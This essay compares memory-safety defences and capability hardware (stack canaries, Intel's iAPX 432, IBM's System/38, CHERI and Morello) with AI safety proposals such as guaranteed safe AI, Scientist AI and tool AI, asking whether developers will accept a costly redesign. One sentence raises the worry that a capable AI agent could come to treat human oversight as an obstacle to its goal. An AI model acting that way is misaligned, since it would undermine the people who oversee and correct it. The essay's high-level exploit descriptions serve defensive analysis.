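# Provably safe and non-agentic AI compared with capability hardware: will developers adopt them?

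## Cheap mitigations, full redesigns and what a capability is

Engineers can respond to a recurring kind of failure in a computer system in two ways. They can add a defence to the existing system that makes the failure rarer or harder for an attacker to exploit, which security engineers call a mitigation. Or they can carry out a redesign, changing the system's foundations so that the failure cannot happen and then altering or replacing whatever depended on the old ones.

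Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, are asking developers for something close to a redesign of those systems. Their proposals include guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and tool AI. Computer designers have faced similar requests for decades. The nearest parallel is capability hardware, a kind of processor that lets a program access a piece of memory only if it holds a valid token for that memory. The leading current design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge developed with the research institute SRI International. If the two situations are similar enough, companies' responses to CHERI and its predecessors are evidence of how AI developers might respond.

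### A buffer overflow, with and without defences

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data of a certain size. Suppose a program written in C reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, and another item is stored directly after them. If the user sends 24 bytes and the program copies them all without checking the length, the first 16 fill the buffer and the other eight overwrite the next item. Nothing in C stops the copy, and an ordinary processor carries it out.

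The harm depends on what the neighbouring memory held. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, gives the example of a variable named isAdmin, which records whether the user has administrator rights. An overflow that changes its value gives the attacker those rights. More often, according to the survey, attackers try to take over the running program. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, the place in the code where it should resume afterwards. If the eight overwritten bytes hold that address, the attacker chooses what runs next.

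A stack canary is a mitigation against this second attack. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, places a known value, the canary, beside the return address and adds a check just before the function returns. In the example, the eight surplus bytes overwrite the canary, the check fails, and the program shuts itself down. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) introduced the original version as a simple patch to an existing compiler. Programmers did not have to change their source code, and protected programs still worked with existing operating systems and libraries. This probably helps explain why canaries were, according to *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024), among the first systematic mitigations to come into wide use.

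Address randomisation makes a different step of the attack harder. The operating system puts a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite the return address doesn't know which address to write.

Both defences leave the bug in place. An attacker who finds a second bug that leaks memory contents can learn the canary's value and write it back unchanged, or learn where the code lies. Neither defence does much to protect isAdmin, because the overflow can stop short of the canary and randomisation moves the buffer and its neighbour together. The abstract of *StackGuard* described a technique that "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities". Fifteen years later, Szekeres and colleagues reported that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey with the same short title, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call such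 defences fragile, meaning that they fail once an assumption behind them stops holding. They note that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not by itself stop attacks that reuse a program's own instructions.

A capability deals with the copy itself. In ordinary C, a pointer is a number that refers to a place in memory, and it can be any number, including one that lies past the end of the buffer. A capability is a pointer that also specifies which stretch of memory it covers and whether its holder may read that memory, write to it or run it as code. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) explains that every access to memory on a CHERI processor needs a capability that authorises it. A program can make a new capability only from one it already holds, and the new one can never grant more than the old, which is what "unforgeable" means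 here. If a program tampers with a capability's bytes, the processor no longer accepts it, because a hidden marker bit that ordinary instructions cannot set records whether the capability is valid.

Cambridge teaches the overflow in *Exercise an inter-stack-object buffer overflow*, in which students compile a short C program for an ordinary processor and for a CHERI one. The program has two adjacent 16-byte buffers and writes one byte past the end of the lower one. According to the university's *Answers*, the write changes the first letter in the upper buffer from "a" to "b" on the ordinary machine and the program carries on, while the CHERI processor blocks the write and the program stops. The function that does the writing compiles to four instructions in both versions. The CHERI version needs no added length check because the store instruction itself compares the address with the capability's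 bounds. In the 24-byte case, the CHERI processor would allow the first 16 bytes and block the seventeenth.

A capability also keeps its limits when a program passes it to more privileged software. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can normally write anywhere in a program's memory. In another University of Cambridge exercise, a program asks the kernel to put 32 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. An ordinary kernel overwrites the memory next to the buffer. The CHERI kernel uses the capability passed with the request, so it cannot write past the capability's upper bound. It reports an error and the adjacent memory is unchanged.

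The guarantee has limits, though. When the processor refuses a write, the program usually crashes, which is better than being hijacked but still a failure. The processor also enforces whatever bounds the software chose. *Adversarial CHERI Exercises and Missions*, by Watson, Davis and colleagues, includes a case where a 128-byte array and an integer belong to one larger object. By default the bounds cover the whole object, so CHERI allows the array to overflow onto the integer. A stricter compiler setting catches the error but breaks some legitimate C programs until programmers adjust them.

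### The 70% estimate

The overflow is one of a large class of bugs that violate memory safety, the property that a program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) divides these violations into spatial ones, where the program accesses memory outside an object's bounds, as in the overflow, and temporal ones, where it uses memory it has already freed (called "use-after-free").

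People who argue for redesigns often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. The figure comes from Microsoft and Google, which count different things. Microsoft counts the vulnerabilities that it fixes and lists in the public CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), whatever their severity. Matt Miller of Microsoft's Security Response Center presented its figure at a conference in 2019, and Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, gives the period as 2006 to 2018, with the share near 70% every year. Google's figure is for its Chrome browser. *Memory safety*, a page by the Chromium project, bases it on 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015 that affected the version most people use. Half of the memory-safety bugs were use-after-free. The two companies have different code and different counting rules, so their agreement is decent evidence that the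 figure isn't just a result of how the bugs were counted.

The 70% figure is a share of the bugs that people found and fixed in large bodies of C and C++ code, and it does not measure attacks or damage. According to Miller's data, as reported from his talk in PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, the number of bugs Microsoft fixed was growing every year, while the number that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. Miller (2019), in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, describes a shift from easy stack overflows to harder attacks that chain several exploits. The mitigations made attacks harder without reducing the number of bugs, so the 70% figure does not prove that they failed.

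The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs also varies. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in Google's phone system in 2025, after engineers had spent years writing more of their new code in safer languages. The share looks much higher in Chrome, which has a large amount of C++ code. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) counts 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs in one October release. If the two counts don't overlap, and the headline is correct only if they don't, memory bugs account for 288 of the 353 fixes, or about 82%. A single release is a small sample, but memory-safety bugs are clearly still a problem.

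### From a compiler flag to new foundations

Mitigation and redesign are the ends of a range, and most real proposals fall somewhere between them. Chromium's engineers describe their options as a spectrum. Near the mitigation end, they put checks in existing libraries that a compiler flag can switch on. Further along, they consider restricting C++ itself, for instance by banning ordinary pointers, and further still, writing code in another language, which requires a bridge between old and new code. CHERI is much closer to a full redesign, since it needs new processors, a changed compiler and operating system, and some changes to applications. It stops short of one because its designers went to great lengths to let people recompile old C and C++ code instead of rewriting it.

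The range measures how much has to change, which is separate from how much protection a buyer gets. A deep change can provide a weak guarantee. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that many strong defences went unused because they slowed programs, clashed with existing code, left gaps in the protection or depended on altered development tools. They found that only defences with a tolerable slowdown reached users. Chromium's engineers also cited resource use when they argued for a deeper change. Their older strategy was to confine each part of the browser in its own process so that a bug could do little harm, but extra processes use up memory, which is a particular problem on phones. The engineers concluded that fixing bugs at the source had become the less resource-intensive way to stay ahead of attackers.

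Szekeres and colleagues compared defences on robustness, performance and compatibility. Those criteria suit a technical comparison. Adoption by competing firms also turns on who bears the cost and on what else is for sale, so the measures for each case are these, with the canary and CHERI as examples:

| Measure | Stack canary | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the guarantee | Catches overflows that run into the canary, unless the attacker knows its value | Refuses any access outside a capability's bounds |
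| What people must rebuild | The compiler | Processor, compiler, operating system, parts of some applications |
| Reuse of old work | All existing source code | C and C++ code, after recompiling and some repairs |
| Running cost | A small loss of speed | Pointers twice as wide, and whatever speed that costs |
| Who pays and who benefits | Software makers pay a little, and their users benefit | Chip makers pay first, and the benefit arrives once software follows |
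| Cheaper rival | Hardly any | Canaries and other mitigations, safer languages |

### The AI proposals

In AI safety, the cost side of this table is called a safety tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts in exchange for safety. Software firms know this tradeoff well, though not by that name. Vander Stoep writes that more security used to mean more process, slower programs or later features. The tax matters most under competition, since a firm that accepts it may lose customers to a firm that doesn't.

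An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program reads the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again. Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Its advocates prefer it because they worry that a capable agent could come to treat human oversight as an obstacle to its goal.

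Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Watson, Moore and colleagues used it to prove security properties of CHERI's processor design. A proof covers only what the specification covers. For instance, a proof that the processor never widens a capability's bounds does not show that the compiler set them tightly enough. The array in the Cambridge exercise could overflow onto its neighbour because the compiler had set its bounds too loosely.

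Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which developers would deploy a system only with a checkable proof, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that it is safe or that the harm it could do stays below some limit. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is a non-agentic system that learns to estimate how probable statements are. Tool AI is an older and looser idea, in which AI informs or assists people, who decide and act for themselves.

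All three seem closer to full redesigns than to mitigations. Under guaranteed safe AI, developers would have to build a world model, a specification of harm and a means of proof before they could release anything. Scientist AI changes what the system learns to do in training. Tool AI may leave the underlying model much as it is, but it removes the product's ability to act unsupervised, which is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent. However, a developer could also add part of one of these designs to an existing agent, such as a guardrail that estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is above some threshold. The guardrail would then work much more like a mitigation.

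Developers of advanced AI compete hard with one another, and they already have cheaper safeguards that leave their systems largely unchanged. Will they adopt designs that are meant to be safer but require rebuilding those systems? If so, what would have to be true of the design, its cost or the pressure on developers?

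## Capability computers before CHERI: Intel's iAPX 432 and IBM's System/38

Capabilities are older than the microprocessor. *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) surveys early systems, including a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn at MIT. Their design gives each running program a list of capabilities. Each entry names an object, such as a file or a stretch of memory, and the operations the program may perform on it. The program picks an entry by its position in the list, but only the operating system can change the list. Levy dates the first industrial system with capability hardware to 1969. This was the System 250, made by the British firm Plessey. He dates Cambridge's CAP computer to 1970.

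Two large American companies, IBM and Intel, then tried to sell capability computers more widely. IBM announced the System/38 in 1978, and it led to a long-lived line of business computers. Intel introduced the iAPX 432 in 1981, but it hardly sold.

### The iAPX 432

Intel began work on the 432 in 1975, intending to implement in hardware something like Hydra, an experimental operating system at Carnegie Mellon University. Designing and laying out the 432's three chips took more than 100 person-years, according to Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432*.

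The 432 treated everything as an object, including blocks of memory, running programs and the processor. A program reached an object through a capability, which Intel called an access descriptor. Each block of memory had one part for data and another for capabilities. Ordinary data instructions could not write to the capability part, so a program couldn't forge a capability by writing the right bits.

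Reading a single byte could take four memory accesses. The processor read the capability, used it to find an entry in a central directory, followed that entry to a table holding the object's location and length, and then read the byte. Small caches on the chip stored recent results, so the processor could often skip the middle steps. The processor also checked each access against the object's bounds. If the 16-byte buffer from the earlier example had been its own object, accessing a seventeenth byte would have caused an error, as it does on CHERI.

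The design also separated procedures from one another. Whenever one procedure called another, the hardware created a "context", an object holding the capabilities the called procedure could use. This limited the damage a faulty procedure could do, but it was slow. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes. Intel got the time below 100 microseconds, but a processor doing nothing else could still make only about 10,000 calls a second.

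Programs for Intel's earlier chips did not run on the 432, so it needed new software. Intel chose Ada, a new programming language whose objects and tasks resembled the 432's own. *iMAX* (Kahn, Corwin and colleagues, 1981) describes the operating system Intel wrote in Ada for the machine. Intel built the operating system with one of the first Ada compilers, according to *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* (Shirriff, 2023).

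The project ran late, and Shirriff recounts how Intel quickly designed a conventional 16-bit processor, the 8086, as a stopgap to sell against Zilog and Motorola. The 8086 came out in 1978, three years before the 432, and IBM chose a version of it for the personal computer. Its successor, the 80286 of 1982, could run 8086 programs. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026), who recalls working for Intel during the 432's development, puts the 80286 at three to five times the speed of the 8086. That figure is one person's memory, but buyers of the 80286 clearly got more speed and kept their software, while buyers of the 432 had to start again. Levy counts only a little over 100 iAPX 432 systems in the hands of universities and customers by 1983.

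### Why the 432 was slow

In early published benchmarks cited by *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985), the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as a VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer. To learn why, Colwell's team used Intel's simulator to trace what the processor did on every clock cycle. The simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so they ran small benchmarks, although Intel had designed the 432 mainly for large systems.

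They found that the Ada compiler did almost no optimisation and often repeated slow calculations. The chip had no registers for local data, no data cache and no way to put constants directly into instructions, so it accessed memory far more often than necessary. It also sent addresses and data over the same 16 pins. Together with a slow bus, these choices left the processor waiting for memory 25 to 40% of the time. It spent only about 3% of its time waiting for its complicated instructions to be decoded.

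Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen gave a fuller account in their 1988 study, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*, whose figures Smotherman summarises in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. They attributed a 25 to 35% loss of throughput to the compiler and another 5 to 10% to weaknesses in the instruction set, neither of which had to do with objects or capabilities. They also listed hardware that would have helped, including registers, wider buses and a cache for access descriptors. Even with those problems corrected and that hardware added, they estimated that the 432's style of object orientation would make it two to three times slower.

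Cantrill's *Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008) quotes the study's conclusion that performance was "dominated, in large part, by artifacts and not by concepts." The figures are less favourable to the concepts than this conclusion suggests. A good compiler would have recovered a 25 to 35% loss of throughput, making programs about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. A twofold or threefold penalty is larger, and Intel could not have removed it without building a different kind of machine.

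However, the penalty covers the whole object system, and looking up capabilities may not have been the slow part. In a 1995 posting that Smotherman reproduces, Colwell responded to the claim that the 432's four-entry address cache had crippled it by saying that his simulations had never shown this. Procedure calls mattered more. The 1985 paper estimated that one standard benchmark would have run 20% faster if programs could have used an unprotected call where they didn't need protection. The compiler made this worse by giving every function its own protected environment, which, as Cantrill explains, forced the processor to switch contexts on every call.

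Cantrill thinks the study put too little blame on the concepts. He argues that the hardware for objects took up so much of the chip that Intel cut the caches and registers, which would make those omissions a result of the capability design. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, partly supports him, saying that the chip sizes practical in the late 1970s forced some of the hardware choices. But lack of space doesn't explain the poor compiler or the lack of constants other than 0 and 1, which Intel left out because its designers believed that those two would cover nearly every need.

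A hobbyist's test reported by Hackaday shows how much the software mattered. Running hand-written code, a 432 calculated 2,048 digits of pi 2.5 times as fast as an 8086. The test avoided the Ada compiler and most of the 432's protection. David Chisnall, a computer scientist who has worked on CHERI, objected in an online discussion started by the user spc476 that calculating pi is nearly all arithmetic, with no memory management. The result is good evidence that the 432 could do arithmetic at a respectable speed, but much weaker evidence of how a finished system with good software would have performed.

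### The System/38 and its hidden hardware

IBM's laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, aimed the System/38 at companies that needed to process transactions and keep databases. At first the machine offered only COBOL and RPG III, both standard languages for business software. According to Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38*, IBM wanted to be able to change the hardware later without making customers rewrite their programs.

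It did this by not letting compilers produce instructions for the real processor directly. A compiler translated a COBOL program into instructions for an abstract machine that had no registers and treated memory and disk as one large store. IBM's system software then translated those instructions into the private instruction set of the particular model before the program ran. Customers could not examine the result. This design required a lot of software. Levy reports about 900,000 lines of high-level code for the operating system and related products, plus 400,000 lines of supporting microcode, the low-level code that implemented the abstract machine.

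IBM called the System/38's capabilities pointers. Each was 16 bytes long and could be stored among ordinary data, which the 432 didn't allow. To prevent forgery, the hardware attached a hidden tag bit to every four-byte word of memory and set a pointer's four tags when a valid instruction stored it. If a program changed any of the pointer's bytes as ordinary data, the machine cleared the tag and the pointer stopped working. CHERI's hidden marker bit serves the same purpose. The System/38 also saved the tags when it moved memory to disk, so pointers were still valid when they were loaded back.

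IBM offered two kinds of pointer because earlier capability machines had not solved the problem of taking back access once a program had handed it out. An authorised pointer contained its own access rights, like an ordinary capability. It was fast to use, but the owner of the object could not revoke those rights. An unauthorised pointer only identified the object. Each time a program used one, the machine looked up the current user's permissions, which took longer but let the owner withdraw access at any time.

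### What survived in the AS/400

IBM replaced the System/38 with the AS/400 in 1988. The AS/400 kept the abstract machine, the objects and the tagged pointers, but IBM removed the access rights from the pointers that customers' programs used. Frank Soltis, one of the designers, wrote in a message relayed by Carr (1998) in *Capability Based Addressing* that IBM had to do this to obtain C2 certification, a US government security rating. The operating system's own code kept using capabilities, but Soltis wrote that the AS/400 as a whole "is NOT a capability-based machine."

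Soltis doesn't explain why the C2 security rating conflicted with authorised pointers, but the problem was probably revocation. C2 required a system to control which users could reach which objects, and an authorised pointer kept working even if the owner later decided to withdraw access. After the change, a pointer in a customer's program only named an object, and the machine got the permissions from elsewhere, so customers' programs no longer held capabilities in the full sense.

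IBM's practice of hiding the hardware from programs lasted much better. In 1995 IBM moved the AS/400 from its own older processors to 64-bit PowerPC chips, which had a completely different instruction set. IBM's translator could convert a program to PowerPC code if the program still carried its abstract-machine instructions. The old machine let customers discard those instructions, and those who had done so needed the original source code or a new copy from the supplier. Simon Coulter, an AS/400 user quoted by Carr, classed the move as "minimal pain". Soltis said that customers would not have to change their code for larger memory addresses either.

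The translator also enforced some of the protection rules. Every compiler had to use it, and it did not produce programs that made up their own pointers. IBM could enforce these rules in software because it controlled the only route from source code to a running program.

### Why buyers accepted IBM's redesign

The System/38's customers did not have to choose capabilities or learn how they worked. They bought a business computer with its operating system, languages and support from one company, and wrote their programs in COBOL or RPG. In an interview with IT Jungle (2017), Soltis recalled customers who switched the machine on in the morning, made a tape backup at night and switched it off. IBM paid to develop the new architecture and could recover the cost from the price of the whole system.

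By contrast, Intel (1981) presented the 432 in a guide for managers as one element that equipment manufacturers would build into larger products. To use it, these manufacturers had to design the rest of the machine and write software in an unfamiliar language before their own customers saw any benefit, and they could buy an 8086 from Intel instead.

IBM's redesign was easier to sell because IBM controlled the whole product, as Apple does with its own chips and software, but compatibility still mattered. IBM also had customers on the System/36, a separate line with its own software, and it had to carry old programs across before it could bring the two groups of customers together. MC Press Online's *Out of the Blue* describes the first AS/400 as, in effect, a System/38 that could run System/36 code. IBM approved the project in spring 1986, when it was losing market share and customers were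 impatient for a way to move to newer machines, and gave the engineers 26 months.

Control by one company also restricted the System/38's market, however well the machine worked. Soltis told IT Jungle that IBM had barred Rochester from building a System/38 larger than the company's smallest mainframe, to protect mainframe sales. IBM lifted the limit for the AS/400.

### Did capabilities sink the 432?

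The System/38's sales show that customers would buy a computer built on capabilities, so the 432's failure needs another explanation. They don't show that the 432's version had acceptable overhead. IBM's machine normally let a called program use its caller's permissions, whereas Intel's set up a separate protected context for every call. Business customers also cared about how many transactions a machine completed, which its speed on small calculations predicted poorly. Fast procedure calls probably mattered less to them than to the people benchmarking the 432.

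Poor execution explains much of what happened to the 432 in 1981. Levy blames its commercial problems partly on marketing that began before the chips and software were ready, and its compiler was very bad. But in an exchange preserved in *the i860 and the 432* (Kay, 2003), Allen Wirfs-Brock recalls that Intel continued the work in a joint venture called BiiN, probably with Siemens, and that this failed too. One failed successor is weak evidence, since BiiN may have had problems of its own, but it suggests that the 432 needed more than better engineering.

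Competition from Intel's own 8086 family best explains why the company did not keep improving the 432 until it sold. Even if Intel had fixed the compiler and added the missing hardware, the object system would still have made the machine two to three times slower, by the 1988 study's estimate, and it would still have had little software. It would have had to win customers from the 8086 family, which was getting faster, gaining programs and already paying for its own improvements. Shirriff describes the team behind the 386, a later processor in that family, as feeling like a "stepchild" beside a more favoured Intel project, until sales of personal computers brought in so much money that the 386 became the priority.

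## CHERI: capability hardware from the laboratory to first chips

The University of Cambridge and SRI International began work on CHERI in 2010 with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's programme asked researchers to be willing to rethink every layer of hardware and software for security. Intel had taken a similar approach with the 432, and its customers had to start again with new software. CHERI's designers instead added capabilities to existing processor families, first MIPS and later Arm and RISC-V, so that programmers could recompile the C and C++ code they already had.

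### How a pointer becomes a capability

On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit number. CHERI widens it to 128 bits and adds a tag, the hidden bit that records whether the capability is valid. The address takes up 64 bits, and the rest hold the bounds, the permissions and the object type. Software can use the object type to seal a capability, so that nobody can alter it or use it to reach memory while it is sealed.

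The bounds consist of a lower and an upper address. Two full addresses would not fit in the remaining space, so CHERI compresses them. Joly and Amar explain in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that it stores the bounds relative to the pointer's own address, in a format like that of floating-point numbers. Small objects get exact bounds, but large ones may get slightly loose bounds, so the memory allocator has to align large objects and leave some padding between them. The format also lets a pointer move slightly outside its bounds and back, because a lot of existing C code does this. The processor raises an error only if the program tries to use the pointer while it is out of bounds.

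Each 16-byte block of memory has one tag, which adds about 0.8% to the storage needed. If a program writes ordinary data anywhere in a block, the processor clears that block's tag.

Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) describes how a program asks the operating system for memory and receives a capability covering the whole region. The program's memory allocator then derives a smaller capability for each object. A capability's rights can never grow, because the processor has instructions that tighten bounds or remove permissions but none that do the reverse.

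In the earlier overflow example, the program moves the capability's address forward as it copies the user's name, and the store fails once that address passes the upper bound, before isAdmin changes. Suppose the attacker instead finds a bug that lets them overwrite a stored return address. On CHERI the return address is also a capability, so the attacker's bytes clear its tag, and the processor raises an error when the function tries to return. CHERI's designers assumed that attackers would know the memory layout, so unlike canaries and address randomisation, CHERI does not depend on a secret.

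Programmers can also use capabilities to divide a program into compartments. A compartment is a piece of code together with all the memory it can reach through the capabilities it holds and any others stored in that memory. For example, a browser could give its image decoder one capability for reading the compressed file and another for writing the finished picture. An attacker who hijacked the decoder could not reach the user's passwords, even though the passwords were in the same process.

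Browsers already isolate risky code by running it in separate processes, but running many of them is slow. According to Microsoft, creating a CHERI compartment can take as little work as allocating a block of memory. Programmers choose where to put the boundaries, whereas the 432 set one up on every procedure call. However, C has no way to express these boundaries. If a program adds an outside object to a list inside a compartment, it gives the compartment access to that object, perhaps without the programmer noticing.

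### Attacks that remain possible

CHERI does not protect against logic errors. If a program forgets to check a password before showing someone's medical records, every memory access it makes is legitimate. CHERI also allows type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another, and the use of uninitialised memory, which the program has not yet filled with its own data. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) ran small test programs for each class of memory bug 200 times. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access but did not catch reads of uninitialised memory, which can expose data left over from the memory's previous use.

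CHERI needs extra software to stop use-after-free bugs, because old capabilities to an object keep their valid tags after a program frees it. The operating system can search memory for these capabilities and cancel them before anything else reuses the space. The tags make the search reliable because they distinguish pointers from ordinary numbers. A simple version would freeze a program for several seconds at a time. Researchers have reduced the pauses by searching only the parts of memory that contain capabilities and by doing most of the work while the program runs. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted for CHERI, has this protection, but the Linux version for Arm's CHERI prototype does not.

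Joly and Amar, who worked at Microsoft, showed what an attacker can do without it. They added a use-after-free bug to a JavaScript engine compiled for CHERI. The bug let them read and write a large part of the program's stack, where they found genuine capabilities and copied them elsewhere with their tags intact. They followed these until they reached one for the standard function that runs system commands, which they used to make the machine send a network ping. They never forged a pointer or exceeded a bound. They also stressed that CHERI had made the attack much harder. The usual next step after such a bug is to gain access to all of a program's memory, but no capability in the program covered that much.

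### Microsoft's estimates of what CHERI would have blocked

Microsoft's security team assessed CHERI against every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. In 2022 Microsoft put the figure at about 43% for CHERI's bounds protection with existing mitigations, and said that also protecting freed memory would raise it to almost 70%. Gao and Melham, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, cite the 2020 study as finding that CHERI would have stopped 31% automatically and 67% with more advanced features.

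The figures are probably compatible. The lower ones seem to describe the protection a developer gets from recompiling, and the higher ones add use-after-free protection, which was still under development. All of them come from a theoretical assessment of one company's bugs from one year. Buyers should also check which claim a supplier is making, because the official evaluation of Britain's CHERI programme uses 70% in one passage and in another repeats a claim that CHERI mitigates 100% of historically reported memory-safety vulnerabilities. The 100% figure may include bugs that CHERI would contain in a compartment but not prevent.

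### Porting software

A CHERI processor can run old programs unchanged, but they get little of the protection. For full protection, developers have to recompile a program so that every pointer becomes a capability, and fix any code that assumes pointers are ordinary numbers.

Software usually needs few changes to run on CHERI. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a 2021 post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how a small team adapted a substantial part of a desktop system, including the KDE environment and its Qt libraries, in three staff-months. According to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), developers changed less than 0.1% of the code across the porting projects that the British programme funded.

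Meignan--Masson and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich, provide a useful check because they did not design CHERI and were porting databases that other people maintain. They tried six, using Morello, the prototype CHERI computer that Arm built:

| Database | Lines of code | Lines added and removed | Average slowdown on Morello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 and 33 | 5% |
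| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 and 9 | 53% in memory, 48% on disk |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 and 3 | Too small to measure |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 and 10 | Negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Ran simple queries only | None reported |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | Not ported | None reported |

All four successful ports required changes to less than 0.1% of the code, which supports the British figure. But the failed ports show why the share of code changed is a poor measure of effort. MySQL depends on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the team found no version of it that used capabilities throughout. A fully protected program can only use libraries compiled the same way, so this one missing library stopped the port. DuckDB's code relied in five places on pointers being eight bytes long, and converted pointers to integers and back, which destroyed their tags. Even after fixing these problems,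 the team could not get complex queries to work.

Some of the code that breaks under CHERI relies on deliberate pointer tricks. Redis, for instance, used the pointer to its first command-line argument to overwrite the others, which are adjacent in memory. CHERI blocks this, as it blocks a buffer overflow, because the write goes outside the pointer's bounds. A programmer has to find and understand each such trick before changing the code.

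Developers' experiences with CHERI differ. In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched developers port software and found that they struggled with CHERI's warnings, error messages and lack of varied documentation. In the British programme, the first group of companies to try Morello rated its ease of use 6.9 out of 10, and the third group rated it 8.2. However, the third group had only four companies, and the organisers had become stricter about whom they admitted.

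### Speed, memory and chip space

The slowdowns in the table vary so much because programs differ in how many pointers they use. LevelDB holds recent writes in a skip list, which it searches by following one pointer after another. Capabilities are twice as wide as ordinary pointers, so only half as many fit in the processor's cache, its small store of fast memory. SQLite and LadyBugDB mostly link their records with numbers instead of pointers and lose almost no speed. Memory use follows the same pattern, rising by up to 66% in Redis and LevelDB and hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB.

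CHERI also slowed whole programs much less than it slowed their parts. In one test of a queue shared between two threads, it added as much as 858% to the time per operation. Real databases spend much of their time on other work, such as interpreting queries and writing logs, so the slowdown has much less effect on their total running time. The 5% figure for Redis may understate CHERI's overhead for this reason, since the researchers think Redis's low rate of operations limited the effect.

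Microsoft's engineers wrote in 2022 that security technologies rarely reach widespread use if they slow programs by more than 5%, and almost never if they slow them by more than 10%. On Morello, Redis slows by about 5% and LevelDB by far more than 10%. These slowdowns are probably larger than CHERI requires, because Arm made Morello by modifying an existing server processor as little as possible, and some parts, such as the 64-bit connection to memory, were not designed for 128-bit pointers. A processor designed around CHERI should do better, but its pointers would still be twice as wide as conventional ones.

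CHERI also takes up space on the chip. UKRI's evaluation lists competition for that space as a barrier to adoption, because chip designers could use it for other features customers want. Cantrill made a similar complaint about the 432. Chips have far more room now, but designers still have to decide what to leave out.

### Morello and the British programme

By the late 2010s CHERI had a working design but no market. Chip makers would not build a processor that had no software to run on it, and software companies would not adapt their code for a processor that nobody sold. Microsoft called this a bootstrapping problem. In 2019 the British government tried to solve it with Digital Security by Design, a programme run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. The government put in £70 million and expected industry to add at least £117 million.

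Most of the programme depended on Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all mobile phones. Arm had been working with the Cambridge team since 2014. In January 2022 it began shipping Morello, a four-core computer running at 2.5 GHz. The most advanced CHERI processor before it had run at 50 MHz on a reprogrammable chip, and its design was roughly comparable to that of mid-1990s processors. Arm sent hundreds of Morello boards to companies, universities and government laboratories, so developers could test large programs at realistic speeds.

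The plan was for Arm to put CHERI into one of its standard designs afterwards. If at least one major mobile operating system then supported it, CHERI would have reached a huge market without consumers having to choose it. IBM's customers had similarly bought capabilities as part of a business computer.

### The July 2025 evaluation

UKRI commissioned the consultancy RSM to evaluate the programme, and the final report appeared in July 2025. RSM relied mainly on documents and on interviews with sector experts and people who had run or taken part in the programme. The evaluation had no comparison group, so RSM could not measure what companies would have done without the money. Many interviewees had reasons to speak well of CHERI, which makes the report's negative findings more persuasive than its positive ones.

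Private organisations contributed over £238 million, about twice the programme's target. Nearly £132 million of this was "aligned" spending on research that companies did outside the funded projects, mostly at large firms such as Google and Microsoft. These firms were clearly interested, but funding research is a much smaller commitment than launching a product. The evaluators thought UKRI's longer-term target of £800 million in private research and development by 2027 was likely to be attainable, provided that companies could buy a CHERI chip for their products.

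No products were live when the evaluation ended. The programme had also aimed for 200 companies to try the boards and judge them favourably, but it missed this target because it never involved that many businesses. Its main scheme for introducing companies to the technology had 51 participants in six rounds. According to the report, 80% of survey respondents rated Morello positively for their future products, but a survey it describes from the winter of 2022–23 had only 14 respondents, six of them businesses.

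Most importantly, the evaluators judged that CHERI was unlikely to reach the market through Arm's mainstream designs in the medium term. They considered the technology sound, but thought that the cost of updating the software was prohibitive and that nobody would do the work without demand from a major supplier of mobile devices or software. On its website, Arm now describes Morello in the past tense as a research programme and says it has "no roadmap or plan" to use the technology in its products. According to the evaluators, Arm is still interested in CHERI and is designing its own system for separating parts of a program to be compatible with CHERI.

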